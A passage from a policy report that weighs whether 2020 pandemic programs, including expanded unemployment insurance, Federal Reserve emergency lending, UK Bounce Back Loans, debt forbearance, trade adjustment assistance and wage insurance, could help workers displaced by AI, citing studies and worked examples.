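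This evidence is weaker than it looks because several policies changed at once that summer, making their effects hard to separate. But it is consistent with the bank data on payment size, and it suggests that how long benefits last matters more than how generous they are. The same review cites research in which unemployed people without benefits were more likely to report trouble affording food and housing. Some people who went back to work may have been desperate for money beforehand rather than lazy.

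### The argument over doing it again

All sides of this debate agree that the 2020 expansion did not go smoothly. Evermore's account is as grim as any critic's, and includes a Molotov cocktail thrown into a state employee's car. She concludes that Congress should fix the regular unemployment system now, because during a crisis Congress can only add new programs to the existing ones.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October, recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits, wider eligibility and better data systems. The institute, which is close to the labor movement, is wary of a separate program for AI job losses because somebody would have to decide who qualifies and Congress might let it expire. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab says that unemployment insurance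 already exists in all 50 states, while a universal basic income would need a new administrative system.

The record of 2020 supports the main argument for expanded unemployment insurance (UI), since the money went to people without work and they spent it. It offers less support for the idea that UI is easy to scale up, because the existing systems broke down as soon as Congress expanded the benefits.

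The New York Post op-ed *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (May 2026), republished by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, attacks a proposal to bring back a version of PUA. The proposal comes from Senator Ron Wyden, the main sponsor of the UI bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October. The op-ed puts PUA's improper-payment rate at 36 percent and quotes New Jersey's labor commissioner, who ran the program there and told lawmakers, "Don't ever pass a program like PUA again."

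The warning is fair, but the 36 percent covers all improper payments, not just fraud. These can include payments with paperwork errors, and PUA produced many of those when states changed their questions halfway through. The stronger lesson is that a government should not promise money to people whose past earnings it cannot check. Congress might avoid that by basing payments to the self-employed on their latest tax returns, though these miss some gig income and don't show whether people have since lost work.

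The op-ed's alternative is to merge 70 smaller safety-net programs, worth over $115 billion a year, into a grant that states could spend on retraining, relocation or other needs. The author expects states to direct this money swiftly, but states could not get unemployment checks out quickly in 2020. The grant would also be capped, so it would not rise with unemployment. Displaced workers would compete for it with people who rely on the 70 programs.

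Former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute argue in *The Wall Street Journal* ("Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition") that economies gain from new technology by moving workers quickly into new jobs, and that safety nets have done little for those workers and could idle millions of them.

The pandemic evidence does not show that temporary supplements did much to discourage people from finding work. It leaves open the effect of benefits lasting two or three years, which nobody tested in 2020, and the results from states that ended benefits early give some reason for concern. Generous benefits would also do more harm if jobs were plentiful in other fields, because more recipients could otherwise find work.

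Unlike furlough, UI does not tie workers to their old employers. In the US recovery, many people who had lost jobs took better ones, and real wages rose meaningfully in low-paid occupations while falling in high-paid ones. Rouse suggests this was partly because American workers had been separated from their employers and had to look for new jobs. It was also an unusually good time to look, with nearly two openings for every unemployed person at times. Still, it is hard to argue that UI stopped people from changing jobs.

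Benefits can also keep people looking for work who would otherwise give up. The research behind Levy Yeyati's model found this effect after the 2008 recession.

### Who would be covered today

The emergency programs have expired and most of the old exclusions are back. The most obvious gap in coverage for an AI shock is young people looking for a first job. Regular unemployment insurance generally requires enough earnings spread over about a year, so a new graduate gets nothing however long the search takes. About 1.2 million Americans earned a bachelor's degree in 2024, according to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* from Equitable Growth, a Washington research group that studies inequality.

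Independent contractors and most other self-employed people are outside the system too, because no employer pays the tax for them. About 16.5 million workers were self-employed in 2025. A freelance translator or illustrator may stop getting commissions because of AI, with no layoff to report. Many part-time workers earn too little to qualify.

People who quit are normally ineligible for unemployment benefits. This could exclude many workers, because employers often prefer to shrink without layoffs, as the airlines did in 2020. If an insurer makes its claims handlers' jobs unpleasant enough, or announces that their department will close in a year, many of them may leave without becoming eligible.

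In 2020 the expansion raised the share of unemployed people receiving benefits to as much as 88 percent, so gaps in coverage can be closed. But the share varied widely by state, from 90 percent in California to 25 percent in Florida, where benefits ran out quickly. Equitable Growth mentions a *jobseeker's allowance*, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but do not qualify for unemployment insurance, including graduates. A flat payment would not require verifying past income, but it would still need good identity checks.

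In addition, fewer people receive unemployment benefits than qualify for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost three-quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Some were confused about the rules, and some found the application too difficult.

### What a worker on $120,000 would get

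Some of the people AI is most likely to displace, such as software developers, are well paid, so state maximums limit their benefits the most. A salary of $120,000 is $2,308 a week, and because of these maximums, few people earning that much would receive half of it, or $1,154.

In March 2020 the average weekly payment was $557 in Massachusetts and $211 in Louisiana, according to *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*, by CBPP, a left-leaning research group. Those payments would replace 24 percent and 9 percent of this worker's salary. High earners get more than the average because they reach the maximum, so the example below uses two invented states, one with a low maximum and one with a high one, but real durations. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for up to 12 weeks, most states for up to 26, and Massachusetts for up to 30.

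| | Low-benefit state | High-benefit state |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly maximum | $300 | $900 |
| Share of a $2,308 weekly wage | 13% | 39% |
| Longest duration | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Most the worker can receive | $3,600 | $27,000 |
| Same, as a share of a year's pay | 3% | 22.5% |

The worker in the second state can receive seven and a half times as much for losing the same job. Neither amount would cover a typical mortgage for long. The pandemic's $600 supplement would raise the worker's weekly replacement rates to 39 and 65 percent, but it would give a cashier in either state more than their old wage.

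### Built for a different problem

Even the more generous state stops paying benefits after 30 weeks, and a worker in Florida would run out in less than three months. An AI shock could leave people searching for much longer. In Levy Yeyati's model, the average wait for retraining and a new job is about 41 weeks even without a queue, and a long queue can extend it to years.

A permanent federal program adds 13 to 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but its triggers work so poorly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times instead. Longer benefits would not answer a broader objection from Maria Monroe of Equitable Growth, who supports stronger unemployment insurance (UI) but thinks it would still fall short. Congress designed UI in the 1930s to carry people through a temporary loss of income until employers started hiring again. It does nothing about a mismatch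 between workers' skills and the ones employers want, or about a region that loses its main employers.

Unemployment insurance (UI) does not teach anyone a new occupation, and a benefit that lasts as long as a restructuring starts to resemble a pension. The lack of retraining is a bigger problem with the other pandemic programs. Furlough and payroll loans did not retrain workers either, and they paid people to stay in their existing jobs. UI at least works the same way whether or not a job is coming back, which is useful when nobody knows whether it will.

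Where UI does fall short, Evermore suggests a cheaper remedy than mass retraining. People who claim UI must register with the Employment Service, a federal-state job-matching agency that has lost most of its funding and influence since it was founded in 1933. State agencies already track which occupations are growing and what they pay, and Evermore wants them to employ enough staff to go through this information with everyone who has just lost a job. For an insurance claims handler with twenty years of experience, this advice might help more than a six-month course. It will not help much in a slump where few employers are hiring, and the staff would need to know more about AI's effects than economists currently do.

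### What has changed since 2021

States have better defenses against fraud than they had in 2020. In March 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to fight fraud and improve payments, and by July 2023 the department had allocated about $1.4 billion to states for these and similar purposes. Officials in several states told GAO that they had bought identity-verification software and were paying people faster.

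Congress halved the funding in 2023 as part of a deal to raise the debt ceiling, and GAO warned that this would hurt future efforts to prevent fraud. In 2025 the Trump administration took back some of the money states had already received. As of September 2023, the Labor Department had not fully carried out 16 of GAO's 26 recommendations for improving the system.

States have upgraded their unemployment computer systems unevenly. According to Rouse's 2024 lecture, some states still used COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and some mailed claimants their login passwords. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reported in May 2026 that some states had improved their systems.

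Congress would therefore probably have to choose a flat supplement again to act within weeks. That worked tolerably in 2020, when most people losing jobs were low-paid, but it would fit an AI shock poorly. In the low-benefit state above, bringing the worker on $120,000 up to 75 percent of their old pay would take a supplement of $1,431 a week. A call center worker who had earned $700 a week and lost their job to the same technology would then receive $1,731 a week, almost two and a half times their old wage.

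## Emergency lending to firms, cities and households in 2020

In 2020 governments lent to firms and cities, guaranteed bank loans to small businesses, and let households postpone debt payments. Postponement would matter to a laid-off software developer with a mortgage, because even the more generous states' unemployment benefits cover little beyond the mortgage payment. Unlike recipients of furlough grants or unemployment checks, borrowers generally had to repay what they owed, so these programs were useful mainly to those whose finances would recover.

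Economists distinguish between illiquid and insolvent borrowers. An illiquid borrower cannot pay today's bills but will earn enough later to repay a loan. An insolvent borrower owes more than its assets and expected earnings combined.

Suppose a hotel and a translation agency each have $20,000 in cash and owe $100,000 this month. The hotel will reopen after a lockdown, and its future profits are worth $500,000 today. AI has taken most of the agency's customers, so its future profits are worth only $30,000. An $80,000 loan rescues the hotel. The same loan lets the agency pay this month's debts, but it then owes $80,000 against future profits worth only $30,000. The new lender bears the $50,000 loss that the old creditors would have borne without the loan.

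Liquidity problems are hard to distinguish from solvency problems in the middle of a crisis. Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, a review for Congress, warned that losses would turn liquidity problems into solvency problems as the pandemic continued.

### Who the Federal Reserve may lend to

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordinarily lends to banks. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows it to lend more widely in an emergency. After the Fed rescued individual firms in the 2008 financial crisis, Congress removed its power to lend to failing companies, as the Federal Reserve (2015) explained in a letter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability and terms of credit* (2022) sets out the remaining conditions:

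- At least five members of the Fed's board must normally agree that circumstances are "unusual and exigent," and the Treasury secretary must approve the program.
- The program must serve an identifiable market or sector of the financial system. It cannot exist to save particular companies from bankruptcy, and at least five borrowers must be eligible.
- The Fed needs evidence that borrowers cannot get adequate credit elsewhere.
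- Borrowers must not be insolvent. That excludes anyone in bankruptcy and anyone who has generally failed to pay undisputed debts over the previous 90 days.
- The interest rate must be higher than the market rate in normal times.
- New lending stops after a year unless the board and the Treasury secretary renew the program.

The insolvency test relies mostly on a borrower's past, and the Fed may accept the borrower's written statement as evidence. The translation agency would pass if it had paid its bills for the last three months, even if its largest customer was about to switch to AI. The Fed can also declare a borrower insolvent on other grounds, but to do so for thousands of borrowers, it would need to forecast each one's business.

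In March 2020, Congress gave the Treasury at least $454 billion to protect the Fed against losses, and the Treasury pledged $215 billion to the Fed's emergency programs. If the Treasury puts $10 billion into a program that lends $100 billion, for example, the Fed loses nothing until losses exceed $10 billion. This protection allowed the Fed to promise to lend far more than Congress had provided, and it moved part of the risk to taxpayers.

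### Large promises, small loans

The first programs, in March and April 2020, dealt with a panic in short-term lending markets. In one, the Fed lent to banks so they could buy assets from money market funds, whose investors were withdrawing cash. The Fed's emergency lending peaked at about $197 billion on April 15, and the amount outstanding in these early programs more than halved within a week. The borrowers were illiquid and no longer needed the money once the panic passed.

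The programs backed by the March 2020 law were meant for longer-term borrowing, and hardly anyone used them. The table combines the final amounts in GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026) with the capacities in an earlier GAO review:

| Program | Capacity | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | $750 billion | $14.3 billion | 1.9% |
| Main Street loans to midsize firms | $600 billion | $16.6 billion | 2.8% |
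| State and city debt | $500 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.3% |
| Securities backed by consumer and business loans | $100 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7% |

Labonte suggests that markets calmed soon after the Fed announced the programs, and that private lenders then offered better terms. Companies issued a record amount of bonds in 2020. Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025) argue in *Whatever It Takes?* that much of the programs' effect came from the announcement itself. They estimate that investors expected five times as much price support if conditions worsened as in the middle case. The promise worked like insurance, which raises a bond's value even if nobody ever makes a claim. Moreira reports in *Whatever It Takes* that the Fed bought about $15 billion of bonds while corporate valuations rose by $1 trillion.

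This insurance may encourage investors to take more risk because they expect another rescue, and that added risk does not appear in the Fed's accounts. The insurance also works only if the problem is lenders' fear. A promise to buy bonds can persuade lenders to keep lending to a hotel chain that will reopen, but it cannot bring back customers a translation agency has lost to AI. If the Fed supported the agency's bonds, it would be paying investors for a loss that had already happened.

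The Fed's program for states and cities lent to only two borrowers, Illinois and New York's public transit authority. Other places could generally borrow from investors, and municipal bond sales reached their highest level in a decade. The Fed's promise to lend probably helped, but very low interest rates would have encouraged borrowing anyway.

The Fed did lend through the Main Street program, buying 95 percent of each five-year loan that banks made to firms with up to 15,000 employees or $5 billion in revenue. Borrowers paid nothing in the first year, promised a "reasonable effort" to keep their staff, and owed 70 percent of the principal at the end of the loan. GAO found that by January 2026, borrowers had fully repaid 70 percent of the 1,830 loans, 17 percent had caused losses, and 14 percent were still outstanding.

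These firms had recovered strongly, but the median interest rate on their loans had almost tripled, from 3.1 percent to 8.5 percent in late 2023. Each extra percentage point was associated with an 18 percent higher risk of a loan going bad. About 70 percent of the borrowers still in the program a month before the end failed to make the final payment on time. Fed officials said that many stronger firms had already refinanced with ordinary lenders, leaving the weaker ones in the program. Stronger firms would also leave first in an AI shock, probably faster.

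A lender can also be repaid in full even when the borrower's workers lose their jobs. The trucking company Yellow drew $700 million, more than any other borrower, from a separate Treasury program for airlines and businesses important to national security. Yellow went bankrupt in August 2023, and its drivers lost their jobs, but its estate repaid the Treasury in full.

In December 2020, Congress banned the Fed from reopening its corporate, municipal and Main Street lending programs. Reviving them in an AI shock would probably require a new law. The government would also have to show that borrowers could not get credit, because high unemployment alone does not meet the legal tests.

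### Britain's Bounce Back Loans

The British government designed its Bounce Back Loan Scheme mainly for speed. From May 2020, small firms could borrow between £2,000 and £50,000, up to a quarter of their annual turnover. They paid no interest for a year and 2.5 percent after that. Banks made the loans and the government guaranteed them in full. According to the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021), the scheme usually aimed to deliver the money within 24 to 48 hours, and banks did not check whether borrowers could afford to repay. Firms confirmed their own eligibility.

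Businesses drew £46.48 billion, more than three times what the Fed lent through Main Street after currency conversion. By June 2025 the government had paid banks for 25.8 percent of the loans, at a cost of £11.15 billion, according to the UK government's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025). That is much more than the Main Street program's losses, but less than the £17 billion that officials early on estimated would never be repaid. Another 5 percent of the loans were in arrears or default, and borrowers had fully repaid only 16 percent, so the final loss is uncertain.

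Britain ran a second scheme alongside this one that guaranteed 80 percent of each loan. Banks had to assess each firm and would lose money on a bad loan. The government has paid out on 9.5 percent of those loans. Wilson and Kacer (2026), in *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes*, studied about a million loans from the two schemes. Compared with loans from the second scheme, Bounce Back Loans had roughly three times the odds of default and about 160 times the odds of being classified as fraud by the bank. Some of the gap exists because the schemes attracted different borrowers, but a bank with a full guarantee also has little reason to reject applicants.

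Banks have flagged £1.88 billion of Bounce Back Loans as suspected fraud, but the true figure is almost certainly higher. Wilson and Kacer found that newer "challenger" banks classified defaults as fraud at only 40 to 50 percent of the main banks' rate, after accounting for differences between borrowers. They also found 1,904 loans, worth £76 million, to companies that had dissolved before the pandemic or were formed after the government announced the scheme. A quick check of the public company register would have caught all of them, much as a payroll cut-off date protected the furlough scheme.

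Recovering the money has been slow. By October 2021 the main investigation unit had received more than 2,100 intelligence reports but could pursue only about 50 cases a year. In December 2025 Parliament extended the time limit for civil claims over COVID-19 fraud from six years to twelve, according to the UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). The new enforcement powers were due to come into use in autumn 2026, more than six years after the first loans.

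The loans may still have been worth it. The British Business Bank's *Module 9 Opening Submissions* (2025) credits the emergency schemes with saving up to 3.5 million jobs. The bank is state-owned and ran the schemes, so it has an interest in the answer. Its own evaluation is also very uncertain, with estimates of how many borrowers would otherwise have closed ranging from 158,000 to 669,000. These jobs cannot be added to the four million that officials attribute to furlough, because many firms used both loans and furlough.

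As with furlough, the benefits came largely from firms that could trade again after lockdown. An AI version of the scheme would attract many firms that could not recover. A small translation agency could borrow £50,000 by self-certifying its application, spend it on a year's rent and wages, and close owing the full amount. Its workers would gain some time, but unemployment benefits could give them that time without burdening the owner with debt.

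### Pausing household debts

The US government let homeowners with federally backed mortgages ask to pause their payments for up to 180 days and then extend the pause for another 180. To get this *forbearance*, they had to state that the pandemic had caused them hardship but did not have to prove it. At the peak in mid-2020, roughly one mortgage in twelve was in forbearance.

Most of these homeowners resumed payments, often after their lender had moved the missed payments to the end of the loan. Those who could not afford the payments could usually sell the house and clear the debt, because house prices were rising quickly. Resuming payments or selling to clear the debt would be harder in a city where many people had lost well-paid jobs for good.

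The pause on federal student loans was automatic and set interest to zero. Congress intended it to last until September 2020, but extensions kept it going until autumn 2023. The government then protected borrowers from the worst consequences of missed payments for another year. When that protection ended, the number of seriously overdue borrowers rose sharply.

The difference in design probably mattered. Homeowners had to ask for forbearance, and many who still had their jobs did not. The student-loan pause also covered people whose income had never fallen, so it was poorly targeted and gave a large group a reason to oppose its end. A forbearance program for an AI shock would work better if borrowers had to request it and each had a fixed time limit starting the day they lost their job.

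### Which borrowers would AI leave short of credit?

Firms selling something that AI can now do more cheaply would be the first to struggle, and lenders are already worried about software companies. Many of these borrow from *private credit* funds, which lend directly to companies in place of banks. In November 2026 Tony Yoseloff of the hedge fund Davidson Kempner said that about a third of US private credit loans in recent years had gone to the software industry, according to 金融界's *“AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力!* (2026). He blamed high interest rates and inflated valuations as well as software's own problems.

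Yields on software loans rose from around 9 percent earlier in the year to more than 13 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears*. About $65 billion of the industry's loans come due in 2028 and 2029, and about $45 billion of that has a very low credit rating. Vukelj (2026), in *Private Credit*, found that new direct lending to software firms owned by private equity is also declining.

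Software companies are not yet defaulting in large numbers. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that private credit defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, with health care the worst-hit sector. Most of the increase came from firms that broke loan conditions, such as limits on debt, rather than from missed payments. A Wall Street Journal analysis of fund reports, summarized by 龙 in *私募信贷风险暗涌*, found bad loans at their highest level in at least five years, concentrated in health care and industries hurt by oil prices. Fund managers feared that software would be next.

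So far, the stress from AI is mainly in what lenders expect. If the lenders are wrong, a central bank's promise of support can be valuable. Suppose a software firm owes $60 million and earns $9 million a year before interest. If its interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent, its annual interest bill rises from $5.4 million to $7.8 million, which is painful but affordable. If nobody will renew its loan in 2028, the firm is illiquid, and emergency credit could save a sound business. But if AI competitors cut its earnings to $5 million, it cannot pay the interest even at 9 percent. A government lender would be no better than a private one at predicting which will happen. The information sector, which includes software publishers, had the best repayment record in the Main Street program, at 84 percent, but that record would not help much in predicting which firms could repay after AI cut into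 their earnings.

The funds themselves are a better candidate for emergency lending. Some have already limited withdrawals because too many investors wanted their money back. If investors also rushed to leave funds with sound loans, the Fed could lend against those loans, as it lent against money market funds' assets when investors fled those funds in 2020. Investors in funds full of bad software loans should take the loss. But private loans rarely trade, so the Fed would have trouble valuing the collateral.

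In 2020 the Fed lent to states, cities and counties only by buying short-term debt that they would repay from taxes or other revenue they expected to collect. A county whose call centers have closed for good would be borrowing against taxes that may never arrive. Unlike a translation agency that has lost its customers to AI, the county can cut services or raise other taxes, so a loan could give it a few years to adjust. Without new money from the state or federal government, it would still end up with a smaller budget and a debt. The 2020 program was generally open only to cities of at least 250,000 people and counties of at least 500,000, and the same limits would exclude many of the places that depend on one large employer.

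How well mortgage forbearance works for a laid-off professional depends on what the next job pays. If the developer on $120,000 from the unemployment example has a mortgage payment of $3,000 a month, a year's forbearance postpones $36,000. If the developer then finds another job at the same salary, the mortgage again takes 30 percent of gross pay, and the forbearance has served its purpose. If the new job pays $70,000, the mortgage takes 51 percent, and the developer will probably have to sell the home after a year of adding to the debt.

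Even then, a year to sell is much better than a forced sale after a few months, especially if neighbors are losing the same kind of job and house prices are falling. Forbearance is therefore probably the most reusable of the 2020 credit measures. It works quickly, costs the government little if most people recover, and goes only to those who ask. But lenders would need to check at the end of the year whether the borrower can afford the old payments and, if not, offer smaller ones early.

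### What central bankers expect of interest rates

Emergency credit is for borrowers whom lenders have turned away, while the Fed ordinarily fights unemployment by lowering interest rates for everyone, so that people spend more and firms hire to keep up. Fed governor Lisa Cook said in a February 2026 speech that ordinary monetary policy "may not be able to ameliorate an AI-caused unemployment spell" without adding to inflation, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026).

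Cook reasons that unemployment is usually a sign of *slack*, meaning workers and equipment that firms would use if customers spent more. In a productivity boom, though, unemployment can rise while the economy grows strongly. Insurers that have automated claims work will not rehire claims handlers just because more people buy insurance. Extra spending then goes to industries that may already be short of workers, and pushes up their prices. Kitco's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026) reports that Cook thinks job losses may come before new jobs in the early stages, so the Fed could face this problem even if AI eventually creates plenty of work.

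This argument depends on spending staying strong. If AI allows the economy to produce much more while displaced workers cut back, firms could struggle to sell what they make. Inflation would then fall, and the Fed could cut rates without much risk. This would create some jobs in other industries but would not retrain anyone for them. Inflation is therefore a better guide than the unemployment rate to how much the Fed can do. Inflation was still a concern in late 2026, when high interest rates were holding back hiring.

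A week before Cook's speech, another Fed governor, Barr (2026), warned in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* that the Fed would have difficulty telling in real time whether AI's disruption was a lasting change or part of an ordinary downturn. If the Fed mistakes an ordinary downturn for a lasting change, it leaves people out of work whom lower rates could have helped. Cutting rates in response to a lasting change raises inflation and creates few extra jobs.

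Lower interest rates would at least help illiquid borrowers. A software firm could renew its loan more cheaply, and a developer might be able to refinance a mortgage. But lower rates would also make it cheaper for insurers and banks to invest in automation, so a rate cut meant to protect jobs could speed up some job losses.

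## US trade adjustment assistance and wage insurance

Most pandemic programs helped people wait for work to resume, but the United States had an older program, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for workers whose jobs were not expected to return. From 1962 to 2022, it offered retraining and long unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have all suggested TAA as a model for helping workers displaced by AI, though often without much thought about what went wrong with it, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

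### Proving that imports cost the job

Workers usually applied as a group, or a union applied for them. A Department of Labor investigator then checked whether imports had cut the employer's sales, whether the employer had moved production abroad, or whether the plant had supplied or bought from such a company. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone the plant laid off during a set period could claim help. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that investigators approved 60.6 percent of petitions over the program's life.

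Trade Adjustment Assistance was generous by American standards. Workers could draw unemployment benefits for up to three years, compared with 12 weeks of regular benefits in Florida. They generally had to be in training to keep them. In 2021 the program spent $441 million on 21,286 people, or about $20,700 each.

Workers often had trouble getting trade adjustment assistance. In the program's first six years, the government rejected all 26 applications that workers filed. Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide, but many workers still waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help. Approval also depended on the administration. Officials approved 81 percent of petitions in 1980 but fewer than 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line.

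TAA therefore stayed small when many workers needed it. Equitable Growth cites an estimate by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse on July 1, 2022, and since then the Department of Labor has had no power to investigate or rule on petitions. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were pending, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). A U.S. House bill drafted in March 2026, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would revive the program and let a single worker file a petition.

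Millions of people depended on the pandemic programs, which made them hard to end. TAA was easier to end because it reached few people and its supporters in Congress often treated it as a bargaining chip in trade deals. An AI version could easily be just as vulnerable if Congress passed it mainly to make some other AI policy acceptable.

### What retraining achieved

Autor, Dorn and Hanson find that the economic and political consequences of import competition continue today, two decades later, in the places it hit hardest. Little of the federal aid went to those places. Congress set up a fund for counties that lost jobs to the 1994 North American trade agreement, but it took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total.

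Evaluations of TAA's aid to individual workers have reached different conclusions. The research firm Mathematica compared TAA participants with other unemployed workers in a 2012 study for the Department of Labor. After four years, the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much working time to training that the program cost society a net $53,802 per participant.

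A 2018 study by Benjamin Hyman reached the opposite conclusion. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, and workers had no say in which investigator they got, so Hyman could compare otherwise similar workers who did and did not get into TAA. Those who got in gave up about $10,000 in income while training, then earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industries and to move to places with better opportunities.

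Hyman's comparison is more convincing because people who choose to retrain may differ from those who don't in ways that researchers cannot see. It also follows workers for longer, which matters when the costs come before the gains. However, it measures the effect only for workers with borderline petitions, which another investigator might have decided differently. The gains also faded in states where training was short.

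Retraining gains that take ten years to accumulate are a concern in an AI shock. A claims handler who spends two years learning bookkeeping in 2027 can be much less sure that the new occupation will last than a factory worker who retrained as a medical technician in 2005. If AI takes over bookkeeping too, the claims handler will have given up $10,000 in earnings during training and will miss most of the $50,000 gain.

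### Wage insurance instead of retraining

*Wage insurance* is a temporary payment that makes up part of the pay cut when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Congress added a small pilot to TAA in 2002 and a permanent version in 2009, for workers aged 50 or over, who are less likely to retrain. A worker who took a lower-paid job received up to half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years:

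$$\text{income} = w + 0.5\,(w_0 - w)$$

where $w_0$ is the old wage and $w$ the new one. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. The total could not exceed $10,000, and people whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

Wage insurance makes each job offer worth more, which gives people a reason to search harder and makes low offers easier to accept. Supporters also hoped that people would use the subsidy to enter growing industries at the bottom and work their way up. But it may steer people into poor jobs and leave them there when the payments stop.

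To test this, Hyman and colleagues matched petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with workers who lost them just before, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the economists measured the same gap among workers whose petitions had failed, who faced the disability rule but had no wage insurance, and subtracted it.

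Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. That effect had disappeared by the fourth year, but eligible workers earned over $18,000 more across the four years, not counting the subsidy. This is about a quarter more than the $68,630 that workers just too young to qualify earned on average over the same period.

Nearly all of the gain from wage insurance came from eligible workers returning to work about three months sooner. They did not end up in worse jobs or change industries more often. Wage offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work, so returning early probably made up for being less choosy.

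The program also paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues found that the extra taxes on earnings and the savings on unemployment benefits alone exceeded the cost of the subsidies. As a rough check, if the government collects a fifth of the extra $18,000 in earnings as taxes, it gains $3,600 per eligible worker. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, but not every eligible worker claimed. Taxes alone would cover the subsidies if no more than about 64 percent of eligible workers claimed them.

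This is better evidence than exists for most of the programs in this area, but there are reasons to be careful with it:

- The comparison group could get retraining and up to three years of benefits, which may have kept some of them out of work for longer. The economists' model suggests that this does not explain the results.
- The study measures the effect at about age 50, and a 30-year-old might respond differently.
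- Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know who they were.

The last of these matters most in an AI shock. When ten claims handlers compete for five vacancies, getting all ten to search harder mostly changes who is hired. If most applicants had wage insurance, employers could also offer lower wages, because the government would replace half of the lost pay. Wage insurance worked about as well in places with high unemployment as elsewhere, which is encouraging, but the program was too small to have affected the number of vacancies anywhere.

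### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Two earlier programs abroad did much less. In Canada, researchers offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay for two years. The effects were modest, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and many couldn't. Germany paid workers aged 50 or over half of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Telling eligible people about the program raised awareness but barely raised use, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job.

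Neither study had enough participants to show whether wage insurance works, so they are more useful as evidence about program rules. The US pilot also had a 26-week deadline and attracted few people. After Congress dropped the deadline, over 40 percent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks to find it. Job searches may take even longer in an AI shock, so a deadline would exclude many of the people who need help most.

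The American rules would also need to change. The software developer in the mortgage example, whose pay falls from $120,000 to $70,000, would get nothing because the new salary is above the $50,000 limit. Half the gap in pay is $25,000 a year, but even without that limit, the cap would hold the total payment to $10,000 over two years, against a loss of $100,000.

### Proving that AI took the job

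TAA's investigators had a fairly concrete question to answer, because officials count imports and a factory that moves to Mexico is easy to find. They still had to use a lot of judgment, partly because firms were often automating while they were losing customers to imports. The differences between investigators gave Hyman a natural experiment, but they also meant that some people got three years of support and others got nothing, by luck.

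AI would make it harder, and sometimes impossible, to identify what caused a job loss. In a 2025 talk summarized by Michigan's Ford School, Stevenson said the relevant question is whether technology can do something more cheaply than a person is willing to do it. Suppose a claims handler costs an insurer $55,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $58,000. The insurer keeps the handler until pay rises to $60,000, then switches to the software. The handler would still have a job if the software didn't exist or if pay hadn't risen, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

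In other cases, investigators would have even less evidence to examine. A translation agency that never bought any AI may close because its customers now use a chatbot. A bank may stop hiring rather than lay workers off. Any employers that now blame AI for job cuts in order to please investors would presumably give other reasons if the government charged them for AI layoffs.

Even careful investigators would often misjudge whether AI caused a layoff. If 300 of 1,000 laid-off workers lost their jobs to AI, and investigators judged 80 percent of cases correctly in both groups, they would approve 240 of the 300 but also 140 of the other 700. More than a third of the approved workers would be ineligible, 60 eligible workers would be turned away, and all 1,000 would have to wait for a decision.

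Officials could skip the investigations by listing occupations at high risk from AI and accepting anyone who loses a job in one of them. Equitable Growth suggests something similar. This would be quick, but officials would have to predict which occupations are at risk. In The Argument, Gimbel points out that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists, and that radiology is now more popular than ever. Subsidies aimed at radiologists would have gone to the wrong people.

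### Should the cause matter?

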